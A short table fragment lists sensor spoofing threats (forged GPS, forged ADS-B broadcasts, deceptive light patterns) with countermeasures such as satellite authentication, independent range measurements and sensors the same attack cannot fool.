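| Forged GPS | No | No | No | No | Satellite authentication and comparison with other sensors |
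| Forged ADS-B | No | No | No | No | Independent range and direction measurements, authenticated broadcasts |
| Deceptive patterns or light | No | No | No | No | A distance sensor that the same attack cannot fool |
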